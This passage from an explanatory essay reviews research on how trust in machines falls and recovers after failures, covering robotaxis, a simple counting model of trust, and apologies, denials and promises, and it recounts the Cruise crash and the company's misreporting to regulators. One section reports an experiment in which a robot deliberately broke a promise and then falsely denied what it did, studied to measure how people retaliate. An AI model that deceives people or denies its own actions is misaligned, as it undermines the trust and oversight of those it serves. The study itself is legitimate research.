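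Hiding that a car is driverless has drawbacks. Police and firefighters need to know that there is no driver to talk to, and a pedestrian may waste time trying to make eye contact. Current robotaxis would also be hard to disguise because their sensors are conspicuous. And if other drivers leave a driverless car less room only because they correctly expect it to brake well, disguising it takes away useful information.

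Enforcement would reduce the incentive to cut off robotaxis without changing how readily they brake. A driver who saves five seconds by cutting one off gains about 3 cents if his time is worth $20 an hour. Fining him $200 once in every 7,200 attempts would be enough to cancel that gain. Robotaxis already record their surroundings, so there would often be evidence.

Real drivers don't calculate so precisely, and they may ignore a penalty they have never seen anyone receive. Most of the cut-ins in the Waymo data were probably legal, so fines would suit only dangerous manoeuvres and deliberate obstruction. Using the cars' cameras for enforcement would make a private fleet part of police surveillance, which could turn more people against the cars.

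The law would also have to apply to the driverless cars themselves. Since July 2026, California has allowed police to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. Drivers may more readily accept fines for cutting off a Waymo car if Waymo is also held responsible for its cars' illegal U-turns.

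## Restoring trust after a machine fails

People have reason to trust a machine less after it fails, and more again if it then works well. The company that runs the machine usually wants trust to return quickly, but trust should return only as far as the machine's current reliability justifies. The experiments on algorithm aversion ended too soon to show whether trust recovers, but other researchers have tracked trust for longer.

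### How trust falls and recovers

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes how trust changed in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with the simulated pasteurisation plant. Over three days, people completed 10 practice trials and 50 experimental trials, and rated their trust after each. One of the plant's pumps responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose a little while the pump worked, fell sharply after each fault, and then recovered over several trials.

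How trust recovers depends on the kind of fault. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, which pass or are repaired, from chronic ones, such as a software bug. Trust falls and then recovers after an acute failure, but with a chronic one it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. In some experiments, a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large fault that always caused the same error, probably because operators could compensate for the constant error.

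Lee and See add that trust may not recover fully even if the machine does, perhaps because operators who have switched to manual control no longer see it working.

Trust recovered much faster in a driving simulator, where 31 people played Tetris while a Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. This group's average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but was back at 5.74 by the next rating. After the last manoeuvre it was 5.99, compared with 5.72 among people whose car had not malfunctioned, a difference that could be due to chance.

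A second experiment, with 47 people, tested the effect of telling drivers about the car's limits beforehand. Some learned that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors. They also experienced a malfunction and a safe stop during practice. The others learned only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

| Drivers whose car malfunctioned | Trust before | Trust just after | Next rating |
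|---|---|---|---|
| Not told about the limits | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Told about the limits | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust barely changed among the drivers who knew about the limits. Learning about the limits had not clearly lowered their trust before the drive, so carmakers may lose less trust by disclosing limits than they fear. But these two groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the malfunction was harmless. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the information from that of the practice.

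Quick recovery of trust can be a bad sign. The drivers who didn't know about the car's limits had just learned that it could fail. Nobody had explained the failure or corrected the fault, yet their trust was almost back to its earlier level after one more manoeuvre.

### A simple model of trust after a failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model trust as a running count of successes and failures. In a simplified version,

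trust = a/(a + b)

Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds a weight w to b. The starting values represent what the person expected before using the machine.

Suppose the insurance clerk's trust in her claims system corresponds to a = 20 and b = 2, which gives 0.91. If w = 3, one failure lowers her trust to 20/25, or 0.80. After n further successes it is (20 + n)/(25 + n), which returns to 0.91 when n is 30. If w = 1, the failure lowers her trust to only 0.87, and 10 successes restore it. In general,

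successes needed = w × a/b

Trust therefore takes longer to recover if it was high before the failure. With a = 99 and b = 1, one failure at w = 3 lowers trust only from 0.99 to 0.96, but restoring it takes 297 successes.

Failures can affect trust more than successes even when both have the same weight. With w = 1, a failure lowers the clerk's trust by about 0.04, while a success raises it by about 0.004. She already expected the system to be right, so she learns little from a success.

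Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with recommendations from an algorithm that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 after a right one. In the model, someone with trust of 0.75 who weighed successes and failures equally would also react three times as strongly to a failure as to a success, so this difference need not reflect a negativity bias, as researchers often assume.

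Guo and Yang provide better evidence that people give failures extra weight. They fitted their model to ratings from 39 people who each worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials, and for most people the estimated weight was higher for failures than for successes. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it worked less well for people whose trust swung widely. Four others almost always reported very low trust, so a company can't assume that good performance will restore everyone's trust.

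### When a failure should count for more

A permanently heavier weight on failures makes trust too low. If a machine is right a share r of the time, trust in the model eventually settles at

r/[r + w(1 − r)]

A machine that is right 90% of the time scores 0.90 if a failure counts as much as a success (w = 1), but only 0.75 if it counts three times as much (w = 3). Serious errors are a reason to check the machine more often, but they don't justify a heavier weight because they don't make its next error more likely.

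A failure can deserve extra weight if it reveals a fault that will recur. Suppose the claims system has just had an update, and the clerk thinks there is a 10% chance that the update introduced a fault. The system would be right on 50% of claims with the fault and 95% without it, so she should expect it to be right about 90% of the time. If it gets the first claim wrong, the chance that it has the fault rises to 53%, and her expectation should fall to 71%.

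Her trust falls further than in the counting model with w = 3, but it should also recover faster. Four right recommendations in a row would restore her original expectation, because a faulty system would have only about a 6% chance of getting all four right. If she waited for 30, she would distrust a sound system for too long.

The successes have to come from cases that the fault would affect. If the system misjudges medieval churches, 30 correct recommendations on ordinary houses are no evidence that it will get the next church right. Once the company has corrected the fault, the clerk should start a new count for churches, because the old failures came from an earlier version of the system.

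People also react to how a failure turns out. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, trust fell by 5.0 points when a wrong recommendation led someone to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 points when the person kept it. The algorithm was equally wrong in both cases, so a clerk who catches a bad recommendation may learn too little from it.

### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

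Researchers usually compare apologies, explanations, denials and promises as messages after a failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples for a robot that has delivered to the wrong room. A short explanation is that the robot mixed up the room numbers. A longer one is that a smudge on its cameras confused the system and a member of staff has cleaned the lens. Another message combines an apology with a promise that the mistake won't happen again, and the denial blames the room information. Only the longer explanation identifies something that has changed, and it helps people judge the robot only if it is true.

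Messages meant to repair trust, such as apologies and denials, have had mixed results. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert's meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found that apologies are often not enough. The studies they chose included groups that received no repair message, a necessary comparison because trust can recover through good performance alone. In some of the experiments that *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews, denying a failure was worse than giving no message.

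Esterwood and Robert also studied people whose robot co-worker failed repeatedly. The University of Michigan, where they work, reports that after three failures, each followed by a repair message, none of the four strategies fully restored trust.

A robot that has failed three times may deserve less trust than it had at the start. In the counting model with a = 20, b = 2 and w = 1, three failures lower trust from 0.91 to 0.80, and it would take 30 successes to justify restoring it to 0.91. A message that restored trust immediately would cause overtrust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) also points out that the next failure may come before trust has had time to recover.

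*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes a study by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. But Nesset and colleagues found that when a robot failed again, trust fell further if it had made a promise after the first failure than if it had not responded. A promise is therefore risky when a company doesn't yet know the cause of a failure, because it can't know whether the machine will do better.

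Blaming outside causes can also restore trust without making the robot more reliable. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment by Bai and Chen in which attributing a robot's failure to external factors repaired trust best. This gives companies a reason to blame the surroundings, but dust or glare will affect the robot again unless someone improves how it handles them.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. People generally preferred the explanatory ones, but disagreed about which kind suited a hallucination, in which a chatbot makes something up. The study asked what people preferred and didn't test responses without an apology, so it doesn't show whether an apology helped people judge the chatbot's next answer. A chatbot's explanation of its mistake can also be wrong.

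### Correcting the mistake in front of the user

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested both words and actions as ways to restore trust. In their experiment, 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it.

In one version, the robot gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. In a second, it played a message apologising, mentioning a possible problem and asking the person to make any corrections needed. In a third, it played a message naming the mistake and apologising, then corrected any misplaced or missing piece itself.

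People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its failures, even vaguely, particularly when the failure had left the puzzle wrong. Their ratings fell less when the same failure recurred than when the failures differed, which fits the earlier finding that people cope better with predictable faults. Because the most specific messages came with corrections for two of the three failures, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of explaining a mistake from the effect of correcting it.

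Other research supports visible correction. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Lane and colleagues in which robots restored trust better when they corrected their own mistakes without asking than when they waited for permission or did nothing. Tabatabaei and colleagues also review an online study in which people trusted a robot more if it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than if it stayed inactive. A robot might therefore gain more trust than it deserves from a repair that fails.

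A robot can safely move a puzzle piece without permission, but an AI agent reversing a mistaken payment could take money from the wrong customer, so it should propose the correction and wait for a clerk to approve it.

### Failures of competence and failures of honesty

When a machine makes a mistake, people have reason to doubt its competence, but good performance can restore their trust. If its maker hides or misdescribes the mistake, people also have reason to doubt the maker's honesty, and therefore its reports of good performance.

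In an experiment with 262 people, deception slowed the recovery of trust between humans. Participants decided over several rounds whether to trust a partner with money, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. Trust recovered when the partner returned nothing in the first two rounds but then returned $9 in each of the next five. It recovered more slowly and less completely when the partner had also falsely said he would return $12. The published study, *Promises and Lies* (2006), found that a promise to change sped up recovery, but less so after deception.

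Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, tested a similar distinction with a robot. The robot played a shooting game against each of 82 people and promised not to immobilise their spaceships, but then immobilised them. It exclaimed to some people that it had hit the wrong button, which suggested incompetence, and celebrated in front of others, which suggested that it had broken its promise on purpose. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

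People were more likely to immobilise the robot in return if it had celebrated or denied what it did. Retaliating meant giving up points, because immobilising an opponent earned about 58 on average, compared with 90 for the alternative.

In an earlier study of people by Kim and colleagues, denial worked better than apology after an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing. Participants watched a job candidate respond to an accusation they could not check. The robot's opponents, however, had just seen it break its promise, so they knew its denial was false.

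The robotaxi company Cruise, controlled by General Motors, had both kinds of failure. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they responded after a crash.

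Cruise's account to regulators was a separate problem. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that officials had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video.

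A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise had stopped its driverless service nationwide within days of losing the California permits. It later resumed testing with people at the wheel, but the driverless taxis never returned. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so lost trust may be only part of the reason. Still, correcting the software was not enough to get the permits back. Regulators depend heavily on a company's own account of its crashes and tests, so once they doubt that account,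 the company has a harder time showing that a correction has worked.

### What to do after a failure

A company whose machine has failed could proceed as follows:

1. Stop using the machine for the kind of task that failed, or have someone approve each output first. Preserve the records.
2. Look for the cause and for earlier cases of the same fault. Include those where somebody caught the mistake in time, since they are equally good evidence of the fault.
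3. Tell users, regulators and anyone harmed what happened. State the worst facts directly instead of leaving people to find them in a video, and say what is still unknown.
4. Correct the fault and test the new version on cases like the one that failed. Use the 3/n rule to decide how many cases are enough. Have someone outside the team check the result, since a remedy may fall short, as regulators suspected of Tesla's Autopilot recall.
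5. Explain the cause, the correction and any remaining limits. Apologise for the harm, and promise only what the company can control, such as publishing test results by a certain date.
6. Let people see the corrected machine work before they have to rely on it. Clerks could decide claims themselves and then compare their decisions with the system's.
7. Measure how much right and wrong advice people accept from the new version, separately for the kind of case that failed. If they still reject good advice, show them the results for those cases.

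Restoring trust in a system without correcting it does harm. Suppose an insurance clerk and her company's claims system disagree on 40 claims for old buildings, and the system is right on 10 of them and the clerk on the other 30. A well-written apology from the company persuades her to follow the system on 20 of these claims, though she can't tell which recommendations are right. On average, she will gain 5 right decisions and lose 15 that she would have made by herself.

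Her trust may also be harder to restore when she discovers the mistakes. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before anyone tries to repair trust in it, because another failure could destroy that trust permanently.
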